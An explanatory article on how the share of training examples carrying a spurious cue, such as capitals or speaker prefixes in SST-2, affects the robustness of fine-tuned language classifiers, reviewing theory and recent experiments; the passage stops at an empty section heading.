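# How the share of training examples carrying a spurious cue affects the accuracy of fine-tuned language classifiers

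## What is varied and what is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, for example "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Engineers now build most text classifiers by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, which means training it further on labelled examples.

Training data often contain a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in those data but has nothing to do with the task. For example, if all the negative film reviews and none of the positive ones happen to be in capital letters, a model can reach a low training error by relying on capitals instead of meaning. As Bihani and Rayz (2024) describe in *Learning Shortcuts*, such models usually score well on test data that resemble the training data and poorly on other data. How poorly they score depends partly on the share of training examples that carry the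 cue. However, "90% of the training data is biased" and "accuracy fell" each have several meanings in the literature.

### From language model to classifier

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words, or pieces of words, from a very large body of text. It turns each text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that reflect both wording and meaning. To make a classifier, an engineer adds a small output layer that converts the vector for the whole text into one score per label, and then into probabilities that sum to 1. Training then continues on labelled examples. For each batch, the computer calculates a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label, and adjusts the network's weights to lower it. This loss does not distinguish correct answers based on meaning from those based on a stray formatting habit.

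Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned two models of about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, as two-label classifiers. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, instead trained chat models to answer with the letter A or B and compared the probabilities of the two letters. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, froze the pretrained network and trained only the output layer, so their results show what a linear classifier learns from fixed vectors, but not how fine-tuning changes those vectors.

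SST-2, one of two tasks that recur in this literature, is a sentiment task in which models classify sentences and phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2*, the dataset's page on the data- and model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 67,349 training examples, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing. The test labels are hidden, so researchers have to measure accuracy on other labelled sentences.

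Each example in MNLI, an inference task, pairs a premise with a hypothesis and is labelled by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, give the pair "It is most natural" and "It is natural", where the premise entails the hypothesis. In their pair "Don't be a cynic" and "Be a cynic", it does not, although the two sentences share nearly all their words. A model that predicts entailment whenever the sentences share most of their words gets the first pair right and the second wrong. SNLI, an older dataset, has the same form and labels.

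Singh worked with two artificial cues in SST-2. Negative reviews went into capitals and positive ones into lower case, or positive reviews got the prefix "Speaker 1:" and negative ones "Speaker 2:". Applied to two rows from a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, these edits look like this:

| Form | Negative review | Positive review |
|---|---|---|
| Original | contains no wit , only labored gags | that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature |
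| Capitals cue | CONTAINS NO WIT , ONLY LABORED GAGS | that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature |
| Speaker prefix | Speaker 2: contains no wit , only labored gags | Speaker 1: that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature |

A shortcut is a decision rule that uses the cue instead of the content, such as "capitals mean negative". The content signal is the evidence in the text that bears on the label, here phrases like "no wit" and "labored". The capitals cue leaves the positive review unchanged, which affects how biased examples are counted.

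### Three tests and the gap between them

Aligned accuracy is measured on a test set where the cue always points to the right label. Cue-free accuracy is measured on a test set where the cue is absent or unrelated to the label. Conflicting accuracy is measured on test examples where the cue points to the wrong label. The gap is aligned accuracy minus cue-free accuracy, in percentage points.

Take 200 test reviews, 100 of each label, the speaker prefix as the cue, and three imaginary classifiers:

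| Classifier | Aligned | Cue-free | Conflicting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the prefix | 100% | about 50% | 0% | about 50 |
| Uses only the content, and is right 92% of the time | 92% | 92% | 92% | 0 |
| Follows the prefix if there is one, otherwise uses the content | 100% | 92% | 0% | 8 |

Without a prefix, the cue-only classifier can do no better than give every review the same label or answer at random, and either way it gets about half right. The classifier in the bottom row has a gap of only 8 points, yet it mislabels every review with a wrong prefix. Cue-free accuracy therefore measures whether the model can still use the content when the cue is absent, but only conflicting accuracy shows whether it follows the cue or the content when they disagree.

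A trained network can rely on the cue alone. Dranker and colleagues built a toy inference task with single letters as sentences and appended a letter that matched the label in 80% of one half of the training data and 90% of the other. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels, so the content predicted the label only 75% of the time. A classifier that followed the appended letter should score 85% on the training data and 0% on a test set with the letters swapped, and the trained network scored 85.3% and 0.0%.

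Published test sets do not always fit these definitions. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned models to classify biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals, with the person's gender as the cue. In their "matched" test set, gender agrees with occupation at the same rate as in training. At 95% agreement, the set has 276 men among 291 attorneys and 276 women among 291 paralegals, so a classifier that used only gender would score 94.8%, not 100%. It would score 5.2% on their reversed set and 50% on their balanced set.

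The term "out-of-distribution accuracy" covers two different tests. Singh tests on examples without the cue, while Grunenwald and colleagues invert the cue, so their figure is conflicting accuracy. A classifier that relies entirely on the cue would score 0% on the inverted test and, if the two labels are equally common, 50% on Singh's.

The accuracy gap also depends on which test sets are used to compute it. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) takes accuracy on a test set with the cue's association with the labels intact and subtracts accuracy on an "anti-test" set with that association reversed. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) takes accuracy with the cue as in training and subtracts accuracy with a randomly chosen cue. For a two-label task with classes of equal size, a cue-only classifier has a gap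 of 50 points if the subtracted test is cue-free and 100 points if it is fully conflicting, so comparing gaps across studies requires knowing what each study subtracted.

### Three ways to set the prevalence

Dranker and colleagues distinguish the prevalence of a bias from its strength, which are often both called "bias". Suppose a training set has *m* examples in which the cue points to the right label, *n* in which it points to the wrong one, and *k* that are unbiased. The prevalence is (*m* + *n*)/(*m* + *n* + *k*), and the strength is *m*/(*m* + *n*). An experimenter can hold either one fixed and vary the other.

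In design (a), which includes the speaker prefix, the experimenter adds the cue to a share *r* of the examples, the cue share, and leaves the rest as clean examples without it. The cue is never wrong in training, so *n* is zero and the strength is 1 whenever *r* is above zero. Only the coverage changes. The neutral point is *r* = 0. At *r* = 50%, the prefix predicts the label perfectly in half of the examples but gives no help with the other half, so the model cannot classify all the training data from the prefix alone.

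Design (b) can be described in the same way, but its unedited examples already resemble one value of the cue. The capitals cue is an example. The SST-2 rows on Hugging Face are in lower case, including names such as "hollywood", so lower-casing a positive review changes nothing. With 2,000 training reviews, half of them negative, and *r* = 90%, the training set has 900 negative reviews in capitals, 100 negative reviews in lower case and 1,000 positive reviews in lower case. Every review in capitals is negative, and 91% of those in lower case are positive. The 100 lower-case negatives are counterexamples, meaning training examples in which the cue points to the wrong label. The unedited positives support the shortcut. If letter case is treated as a cue with two values, its agreement with the label is (1 + *r*)/2, so a nominal 90% is really 95%, with all the disagreement among the negative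 reviews.

The absence of a cue is also informative in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with the word "honestly". They removed the word from Yelp reviews, then inserted it with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% for reviews with one, two, three, four or five stars respectively. For weaker versions of the cue, they scaled these probabilities down. At full strength, a review without "honestly" cannot have five stars, and if the ratings are equally common, it has one star 40% of the time. Even an explicitly neutral cue can be informative. In a task on grading mathematics solutions, Matton and colleagues appended a statement that a solution is correct, that it is incorrect, or that the writer is unsure. In their main setting, the "unsure" statement appeared with 47.5% of the correct solutions and 2.5% of the incorrect ones, which makes it strong evidence of correctness.

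In design (c) every example has some value of the cue, and a share *p*, the agreement rate, has the value that matches the label. With two labels, the neutral point is 50%, where the cue contributes nothing to the model's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two label probabilities), so Matton and colleagues let *p* run from 0.5 to 1. Grunenwald and colleagues used 70% in one half of the training data, 90% in the other half, and 0% in the test set. Singh's MNLI experiment also uses this design. Singh merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, split the examples at the median word overlap, and sampled until a target fraction had the overlap value that matches the label. In a "0% bias" training set, overlap therefore always points to the wrong label, which makes the set as biased as the 100% set, but in the opposite direction.

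In a variant of design (c), the neutral point is again zero. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, gave each SNLI training example a token that encoded the true label with probability *p*, their "cheating rate", and a random label otherwise. If the random label is equally likely to be any of the three, the token agrees with the true label at a rate of *p* + (1 − *p*)/3. A cheating rate of 0.9 then gives 93.3% agreement, and 0.6 gives 73.3%.

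So for 2,000 training examples, "90%" can mean 200 clean examples and no counterexamples (the prefix), 100 counterexamples that all have the same label (capitals), 200 counterexamples (gender or word overlap), or about 133 (the cheating token). These are different amounts of evidence against the shortcut, and different kinds of it. The absolute number also depends on the size of the training set:

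| Cue share or agreement rate | Left of 2,000: clean in (a), counterexamples in (c) | Left of 10,000: clean in (a), counterexamples in (c) | Counterexamples in (b), of 2,000 | Counterexamples in (b), of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 90% | 200 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 95% | 100 | 500 | 50 | 250 |
| 99% | 20 | 100 | 10 | 50 |

Singh used both sizes on SST-2, with 2,000 training reviews in the probing experiments and 10,000 in the comparison of remedies. At 99%, the smaller set has as many clean examples as the larger one would have at 99.8%.

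### What would count as smooth or abrupt

Singh asks whether robustness "collapses smoothly as bias increases". The answer depends on what one puts on the horizontal axis.

The obvious measure is the slope per percentage point, which is the number of points of accuracy the model loses when the cue share rises by one point. An alternative is the slope per halving of the clean examples, those without the cue. The second can stay constant while the first rises steeply. For example, suppose a model has a cue-free accuracy of 90% at a cue share of 50% and loses 5 points each time the number of clean examples halves. Its accuracy is then about 78% at a cue share of 90%, 73% at 95% and 62% at 99%. The average loss per percentage point is 0.3 points between 50 and 90%, 1 point between 90 and 95%, and 2.9 points between 95 and 99%. Accuracy therefore drops sharply at high cue shares on an ordinary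 plot, but follows a straight line against the number of clean examples on a logarithmic axis. In general, a loss of *c* points per halving is a slope of *c*/(100 (1 − *r*) ln 2) per percentage point at cue share *r*, which grows without limit as *r* approaches 1.

Strictly, an "abrupt" change would be a discontinuity, meaning that accuracy jumps at some critical share however small the step across it. No experiment can show this directly, because the share can't change by less than one example, which is 0.05 percentage points in a set of 2,000. An experiment could show that most of the fall stays within an ever narrower interval as the measured shares get closer together. A sweep that goes straight from 95% to 99% cannot show this, because it removes 80 of the last 100 clean examples in one step. Sampling noise also makes small changes hard to detect. On a test set of 500 examples, the size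 in Singh's SST-2 probing experiments, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a kink of three or four points in a single run is weak evidence of a real change.

The bottom of the curve also needs careful interpretation, because a model that no longer uses the content can still give every test example the same label. Its accuracy then equals that label's share of the test set. The share of the larger class is therefore a rough floor, 50% for a balanced sentiment test and 33% for three equally common labels. The curve goes flat there because accuracy on a cue-free test has no further to fall, which can be mistaken for the end of a sudden transition. With the capitals cue, a classifier that relies only on the cue labels every review in a lower-case test set "positive", so its accuracy equals the share of positive reviews.

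Merging labels can raise the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the same answer. If three inference labels are equally common, merging two of them into "non-entailment" means that always answering "non-entailment" scores 67%. An accuracy of 80% is then 13 points above this baseline, instead of the 30 points it would be with two equally common classes. Dranker and colleagues weighted the training loss by class size for this reason and reported macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes. Always answering "non-entailment" scores 0.40 on that measure. Matton and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Its chance level is 0.5 regardless of class sizes.

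## Theory: why the gap grows and where it steepens

Even a classifier with unlimited data and no quirks of training would lose accuracy as a cue became more reliable, and on an ordinary plot its accuracy curve would steepen as the cue's reliability approached 100%. Experimental results need an explanation in terms of how neural networks learn only where they depart from this baseline.

### The cue as a constant added to the evidence

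Matton and colleagues derive the baseline from Bayes' rule. Suppose a review has content *x* and cue value *s*, and suppose that within each label the cue is independent of the content, so that among the positive reviews an enthusiastic one is no more likely to have a given cue value than a lukewarm one. The odds then multiply:

P(positive | *x*, *s*) / P(negative | *x*, *s*) = [P(positive | *x*) / P(negative | *x*)] × [P(*s* | positive) / P(*s* | negative)]

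Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If a classifier has learned the training distribution exactly, its log-odds are the log-odds from the content plus a term that depends only on the cue value. A given cue value therefore shifts the log-odds of every review by the same amount, however ambiguous the content is.

If a two-valued cue agrees with the label at the same rate *p* in both classes, the constant is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) towards the label the cue points to. It is 0 when *p* is 50%, 1.10 at 75%, 2.20 at 90%, 2.94 at 95% and 4.60 at 99%.

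Suppose the content of a negative review alone gives log-odds of 3 for "negative", which is a probability of 95%. If the cue points to "positive", the content still contributes 3, but the probability of "negative" drops to 69% at an agreement rate of 90% and to 51% at 95%. At 99% it is 17%, and the classifier gets the review wrong.

The same sum gives the accuracy on a whole test set. Let the content alone give 93% accuracy, and let the content log-odds in favour of the correct label follow a normal distribution with mean 4.36 and standard deviation 2.95. (The two numbers go together. Log-odds that match real frequencies and have this shape must have a variance of twice the mean.) A cue that points the right way raises the mean by the constant, and a cue that points the wrong way lowers it. For the cue-free test, half the cues are right and half are wrong:

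| Agreement rate in training | Log-odds from the cue | Aligned | Conflicting | Cue-free | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 97% | 87% | 92% | 5 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 99% | 77% | 88% | 11 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 99% | 68% | 84% | 15 |
| 99% | 4.60 | nearly 100% | 47% | 73% | 27 |

This curve steepens smoothly, with no kink. Cue-free accuracy falls by 0.1 points per percentage point at an agreement rate of 75%, by 0.5 at 90%, by 1.2 at 95% and by 6.7 at 99%. The steepening comes from plotting agreement as a percentage. Beyond 90%, each halving of the counterexamples adds about 0.7 to the cue's log-odds and lowers accuracy by roughly four to five points. The ideal learner would therefore also show a collapse in accuracy between 95% and 99%.

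The agreement rate at which the fall becomes serious depends on the strength of the content signal. In the example, a wrong cue outweighs the content of the median review once the agreement rate passes 98.7%, and accuracy on conflicting examples drops below 50%. If the content gave only 80% accuracy, with log-odds of the same form, this drop would come at an agreement rate of about 80%. At an agreement rate of 90%, accuracy on conflicting examples would be 32% instead of 77%. The fall should therefore become serious at much lower agreement rates on a hard task than on an easy one, even with the same cue.

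The derivation assumes that the cue and the content are independent within each label. This is plausible for a prefix that an experimenter attaches at random, but doubtful for word overlap in MNLI, because the overlapping words are also part of the content. If the cue partly repeats evidence in the content, the sum counts that evidence twice, and the correct shift varies from text to text. Matton and colleagues also assume that every cue value occurs with both labels.

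### The baseline when the cue is never wrong

The speaker prefix violates that last assumption. "Speaker 1:" occurs only with positive reviews, so its log-odds are infinite and the ideal learner follows it regardless of the content. Conflicting accuracy is therefore 0% at any cue share above zero. This is a real discontinuity, but it occurs at a cue share of zero, not near 100%.

A missing prefix, by contrast, is no evidence about the label if the experimenter adds the prefix to the same share *r* of both classes. Its probability is 1 − *r* under either label, so the ratio is 1 and the constant is 0. The ideal learner therefore keeps its 93% accuracy on cue-free reviews at a cue share of 10%, 90% or 99%. The training data fail to determine how to classify an unprefixed review only when the share is exactly 100%.

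So if cue-free accuracy falls as more training examples carry the prefix, the cause must be either that the model has too few clean examples to learn the task or that the training procedure makes poor use of the prefixed ones, not the statistical value of the prefix. An experimenter can distinguish these two causes by training a second model on only the clean examples. If the two models score the same, the first learned nothing about the content from the prefixed examples, and the shortage of clean examples explains the whole fall. If the first model scores lower, training on the prefixed examples reduced its accuracy.

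A learner could also beat the model trained on the clean examples alone. Prefixed reviews are labeled too, so a program that counted which words occur in positive and negative reviews would learn as much about "no wit" from a prefixed review as from a clean one. Fine-tuning does not count words this way, for reasons explained below.

The baseline does fall for the capitals cue. All positive reviews are in lower case, but only a share 1 − *r* of the negative ones are, so lower case adds −ln(1 − *r*) to the log-odds for "positive". As the cue share rises from 50% to 90%, 95% and 99%, this term grows from 0.69 to 2.30, 3.00 and 4.61. With the content signal from the table, the ideal learner's accuracy on a balanced, all-lower-case test set falls from 92% to 87%, 84% and 73%. The errors are mostly on negative reviews. At a cue share of 99%, the learner classifies nearly all the positive reviews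 correctly but only 47% of the negative ones. If a fine-tuned model shows this pattern, its errors may come from correctly fitting biased data rather than from failing to learn the content.

A nominal 90% corresponds to a log-odds constant of 2.20 for gender in the biographies and 2.30 for lower case. With the three-label cheating token of He, Zha and Wang, a cheating rate of 0.9 makes the indicated label 28 times as likely as either alternative, a constant of 3.33. The constant for the prefix is infinite, but one counterexample among 2,000 prefixed reviews would lower the estimated log-odds to about 7.6, and the content of roughly 14% of reviews in the example is strong enough to overcome that.

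### Gradient starvation

Fine-tuning approaches the ideal learner only indirectly, by lowering the cross-entropy loss. A training example's margin, *m*, is the log-odds that the network gives in favour of the correct label. The gradient that the example contributes is proportional to 1/(1 + e^*m*). This factor is close to 1 for an example that the network gets badly wrong, 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.018 at 4.

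The margin does not depend on where the evidence came from. Once the prefix alone gives a review a margin of 4, the words "no wit" in that review receive only 0.018 of the largest possible push, even though they are just as informative. At a margin of 0, each review receives 0.5 of the largest push, so a training set of 2,000 such reviews has a total of 1,000. If 1,800 of them have a prefix that the network has already learned, these contribute about 32, and the 200 clean reviews, still at a margin of 0, contribute 100. At a cue share of 99%, the prefixed reviews contribute 36 and the clean ones 10. The total push available for learning from content therefore falls from 1,000 to 132 and then to 46.

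This arithmetic assumes that the network learns the cue first. Until it does, every example also trains it to use the content. A pretrained language model may already represent sentiment in a form that the output layer can learn to use quickly, which would reduce the cue's head start. Clean reviews also keep contributing to the gradient until the network fits them, so at any cue share below 100% the network still gets some training signal from the content.

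*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named the effect gradient starvation and proved a bound on it. In the paper's setting, every example of one class contains feature A, a fraction *f* also contains feature B, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Training stops when the network reaches a required confidence on every example of the class. The log-odds for an example containing only B are then at most *f* times those for an example containing only A. If the required confidence is 99.99%, the confidence on B alone is at most 99% when half the examples contain B, 86% when a fifth do, 72% when a tenth do and 52% when one in a hundred does.

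The decline is gradual because the bound on the log-odds is a straight line in *f*. The decline is in confidence rather than accuracy, and a classifier that is 52% confident in the right label still classifies the text correctly. Weakly learned content leads to errors only when something else, such as a wrong cue or a bias in the output layer, favors another label. The bound therefore predicts more damage to conflicting accuracy than to accuracy on texts with no cue. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that examples of different classes do not activate the same neurons at the start of training.

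In an accompanying experiment, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened all the dog pictures and darkened all the cat pictures in a training set. The network scored 100% on test pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones. Every training example carried the cue, so the experiment gives only the endpoint of the curve and does not show how accuracy changes at lower shares.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the theory to very wide networks, whose weights move so little in training that the output is almost a linear function of them. They split the training data into features, each with a strength, and proved that when two features overlap in the examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Their result is a negative derivative, so it describes a gradual trade-off. The theorem varies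 a feature's strength, not the share of examples that contain it. Other things being equal, though, a cue in more examples is a stronger feature in their sense, so a similar trade-off with prevalence is likely.

One of their illustrations shows a more abrupt change. They trained a small network on two interlocking groups of points in a plane, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network learned to rely on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, the usual forms of regularization and a different optimizer did not bring the curved boundary back. The small shift had made one feature sufficient to classify every training example. The speaker prefix is sufficient in this way only when the cue share is exactly 100%, with no clean reviews. The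 illustration is therefore a reason to expect an abrupt change at the very end of the scale, and a weaker reason to expect one at 95%.

### Margins and memorized exceptions

A second line of theory concerns the solution that training reaches, rather than how training reaches it. A network with enough parameters can fit its training set in many ways. For linear classifiers on linearly separable data, gradient descent on the cross-entropy slowly approaches one particular solution, the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

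*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) begins with a case in which the maximum-margin solution ignores the cue. Each example has two coordinates. The content coordinate is always +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the cue coordinate agrees with the label at a rate *p*. As long as *p* is below 100%, the training set contains all four combinations of content and cue. The content coordinate alone separates the classes with the widest possible margin, however many examples sit at each of the four points, so the weight on the cue is zero at both 60% and 99.9%. Under these assumptions, the weight jumps from zero only at exactly 100%, when no counterexamples remain. The training set then has only two distinct points, and the widest margin runs diagonally between them, so the solution uses both coordinates.

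Nagarajan and colleagues point out that real classifiers do not behave like this, and trace the difference to a property of real data. The more examples a classifier has to fit by content, the larger the weights it needs, probably because a larger sample contains more hard cases. It can keep its weights smaller by giving the cue some weight, which fits the aligned examples, and fitting only the few counterexamples by content. They call this a geometric skew.

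Their theorem expresses it through a ratio, ρ, the size of the weights needed to fit the counterexamples by content divided by the size needed to fit all the examples. With cue values of +1 and −1, the max-margin weight on the cue lies between 1 − 2√ρ and 1/ρ − 1. When half the examples are counterexamples, ρ is close to 1 and the upper bound forces the cue weight towards 0. As the counterexamples disappear, ρ shrinks towards 0 and the lower bound rises to 1. On handwritten digits with an added cue, accuracy under a reversed cue fell progressively as the agreement rate rose from 50% to 100%, which is consistent with a gradual effect.

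The bounds are loose in between. Reversing the cue changes an example's margin by twice the cue weight, so a cue weight above 0.5 is enough to turn a margin of 1 negative. The lower bound guarantees a weight that large only when ρ is below 1/16. If the required weights grew with the square root of the number of examples, ρ would be that small only at agreement rates above 99.6%. The theorem allows serious loss of accuracy at much lower rates but does not guarantee it.

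Training for a limited time makes a classifier use the cue even where the geometry gives no reason to. In the four-point example, the first updates push the cue weight up in proportion to 2*p* − 1, the average agreement between cue and label. Later updates would remove it, but only slowly, because by then the network fits the examples well and the gradients are small. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that after training time *t* the contribution of the cue, relative to that of the content, is at most of the order of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/ln *t*. The numerator is the ideal learner's constant again. Because the denominator is a logarithm, longer training lowers the bound very slowly. If the bound were tight, moving from 90% to 99% agreement would slightly more than double the reliance on the cue. Training would then have to continue for nearly 1.9 million units of time to bring that reliance down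 to the level reached after 1,000 units at 90%.

They also prove a lower bound, with ln[(1 + *p*)/(1 + √(*p*(1 − *p*)))] as the numerator. This numerator rises only from 0.38 to 0.59 between agreement rates of 90% and 99%, and it never exceeds 0.69. So more agreement between cue and label provably slows the recovery, but the steep rise near 100% appears only in the upper bound. This result is probably more relevant to fine-tuning than the max-margin limit, because engineers stop training early. Matton and colleagues, for example, trained for six epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the model from the best one.

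Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, also attribute shortcut learning to the preference for wide margins. Their linear task contains a stable feature that predicts the label perfectly and a shortcut feature scaled up by a factor *B*. The model still depended more on the shortcut after training had reduced the loss to about 10⁻⁹, so poor optimization cannot be the explanation. It classified most examples by the shortcut and overfitted the rest. A large *B* makes the weight on the shortcut grow faster, so a conspicuous cue can reduce accuracy at a prevalence where a faint one would not. Capital letters change every word of a review, while a speaker prefix adds only a few tokens at the start, so these two cues may well differ in how conspicuous they are. The margin argument explains why a model would rely on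 a cue when it has a perfect alternative, but deriving how that reliance changes with prevalence requires a further assumption, such as the growth of the weights in Nagarajan and colleagues' account.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) argues that training favours whichever solution requires less memorization, because memorizing takes large weights. An overparameterized model has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example, so it can memorize exceptions using accidental details of each one. A model that relies on the cue has to memorize the examples that contradict the cue, while one that relies on the content has to memorize the examples it would otherwise get wrong.

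If the content predicts the label correctly in 93% of training examples, a model that relies on content must memorize the other 7%, whatever the cue's agreement rate. A model that relies on the cue must memorize 10% at an agreement rate of 90% and 5% at 95%. If a model used whichever solution left fewer examples to memorize, it would switch from content to cue at 93%, where the cue becomes the better predictor. But a model can put some weight on each, and then the balance shifts gradually around that rate.

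In a simulation with 3,000 training examples and an agreement rate of 90%, Sagawa and colleagues varied the number of parameters and measured the error in the worst group, where a group is a combination of label and cue value. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. But at an agreement rate of 50%, adding parameters reduced worst-group error. Large models increased worst-group error more when the cue was less noisy relative to the content.

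Sagawa and colleagues weighted the loss for these models so that all four groups counted equally, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. This weighting would reduce the ideal learner's constant for the cue to zero. It helped small models but not large ones, because a model that fits every training example perfectly has almost no loss left to reweight. Without the weighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

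Their theorem shows that a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds of some group wrong if at least 2,000 of every 2,001 training examples are aligned and several other conditions hold. That share is a sufficient condition used in the proof, and damage begins at lower shares, since the simulation finds harm at 90%. The theorem also requires at least 100 counterexamples, and therefore at least 200,100 training examples, about three times as many as SST-2 contains. An ideal learner trained without weighting would do even worse under these conditions. If the content is right 84% of the time, the most the theorem allows, and the cue has log-odds of 7.6, this learner would get over 99% of the conflicting examples wrong. The theorem's contribution is to show that weighting the loss does not repair the damage in a large enough model.

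Experiments from the work on memorization and skew also suggest that a fixed number of counterexamples offers less protection in a larger biased training set. Sagawa and colleagues cut the larger groups in a dataset of celebrity photographs to the size of the smallest of the four, which left only 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on the remaining photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with more than 60% for large networks trained on all the photographs with a weighted loss. Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated the aligned examples until they outnumbered the counterexamples by 10 to 1. The networks became more dependent on the cue, even though the duplicates added no new information. Both experiments kept the same counterexamples and changed only their share. However, both used images, and in neither did the minority consist of clean examples without a cue, so the conclusion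 may not carry over to the speaker prefix.

### Cues as the leading directions of a kernel

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue that wide margins are only part of the explanation. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns across the data that the network learns independently of one another, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue. Lim and colleagues study linear networks trained with a squared-error loss on data that fall into clusters, such as "positive with the matching cue" and "negative with the wrong cue". Patterns associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner.

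They also calculate the weight each pattern has after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight of a cluster's pattern is π/(π + *v*), where π is the cluster's share of the data and *v* is the average variance within clusters. The weight changes smoothly and drops to half its maximum when π equals *v*, so the fall can come early or late depending on *v*.

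Suppose the counterexamples form two equal clusters, one for each label. With a variance of 0.1, each has a weight of 0.33 at an agreement rate of 90% and 0.05 at 99%, while an aligned cluster stays above 0.8. With a variance of 0.001, a counterexample cluster still has a weight of 0.98 at 90% and 0.83 at 99%, and it falls to 0.5 only at 99.8%. Tight clusters produce a long plateau followed by a late fall, which could look like a sudden transition if few points are measured. Lim and colleagues found the same dependence in a two-dimensional test with a small nonlinear network, where cluster size tilted the boundary when the clusters were spread out but had no effect when they were very compact.

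The assumption of right angles doesn't fit text with a cue well, since the clusters of positive and negative reviews that share a prefix should lie closer together. The formula is more useful for understanding what controls the shape than for predicting results on any particular dataset.

The disagreement about margins concerns a penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed on the squared size of the network's outputs, which stops the margins from growing. On coloured digits whose colour agreed with the label 80 or 90% of the time in the training set and 10% of the time in the test set, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. Lim and colleagues prove that in a linear network, as this penalty becomes very strong, the relative weights of the patterns approach those for squared error, which still favour the larger clusters. The two findings are compatible. Growing margins can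 increase the dependence on a cue, but some dependence remains without them because the cue helps to predict the labels of scattered training data. This remaining dependence is close to the ideal learner's.

### When a real jump is possible

On the coloured digits, even the ideal learner changes abruptly. The experimenters made a quarter of the labels wrong at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time, and every digit has the same content log-odds of 1.10. Once the agreement rate exceeds 75%, the colour outweighs the content on every digit, and the ideal learner's conflicting accuracy, measured against the noisy labels, drops from 75% to 0%. With an average agreement rate of 85%, the ideal learner would follow the colour and score 10% on the test set, not far below the ordinary network's 23.7%. The toy inference task of Dranker, He and Belinkov was built the same way,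 so the ideal learner would follow the cue there too, as the trained network did.

So the average accuracy of the content is not enough to predict the curve. If every review in the earlier example had the same content log-odds of 2.59, the content alone would still give 93% accuracy. Cue-free accuracy would then stay at 93% until the agreement rate reached 93%, and drop to 50% immediately above it. With the normal distribution of content log-odds, cue-free accuracy is still 84% at an agreement rate of 95%. The two cases differ only in how much the reviews vary in clarity. Some SST-2 texts carry far more sentiment than others, which makes a gradual curve more likely. A jump is more likely in a synthetic task with uniform label noise, and the threshold found there is a poor guide to film reviews.

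## Experiments with capitalization and speaker prefixes

For film reviews, theory predicts that accuracy falls gradually as the cue share rises, though the fall looks steep near 100% because the horizontal axis is a percentage. Singh's SST-2 experiments, which appeared in the student research workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, test this with two cues, the same two models and one training recipe. With the capitals cue, accuracy stays close to the ideal learner's up to a cue share of 95% and drops well below it at 99%. The speaker prefix lowers accuracy less. This difference probably has more to do with how SST-2 is written than with capital letters being more conspicuous.

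### The training runs

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B for three epochs on texts of at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each weight update used 64 reviews, combining the gradients of two batches of 32. The learning rate, which scales the size of an update, was 2 × 10⁻⁵. The random seed, which fixes chance elements such as the order of the examples, was 42. The main plots mark cue shares of 50, 80, 90, 95 and 99%, and the text adds results at 0%.

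The paper does not state how many reviews the sweep used. For SST-2, it gives 2,000 training and 500 test reviews for the probing experiments, and 10,000 and 2,000 for the comparison of remedies. The sweep probably used the smaller size. With 500 test reviews, every accuracy or gap would be a multiple of 0.2 points, as are all nine that Singh prints to one decimal place for the SST-2 sweep. With 2,000 test reviews, about half of the figures should end in an odd digit, and the chance of all nine ending in an even digit would be about 1 in 500. The results of the larger runs do include figures ending in odd digits, such as a gap of 11.5 points.

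Each run in the sweep therefore almost certainly used 2,000 reviews, which means about 94 updates. At a cue share of 99%, only 20 of those reviews lacked the cue.

### Accuracy with and without the cue

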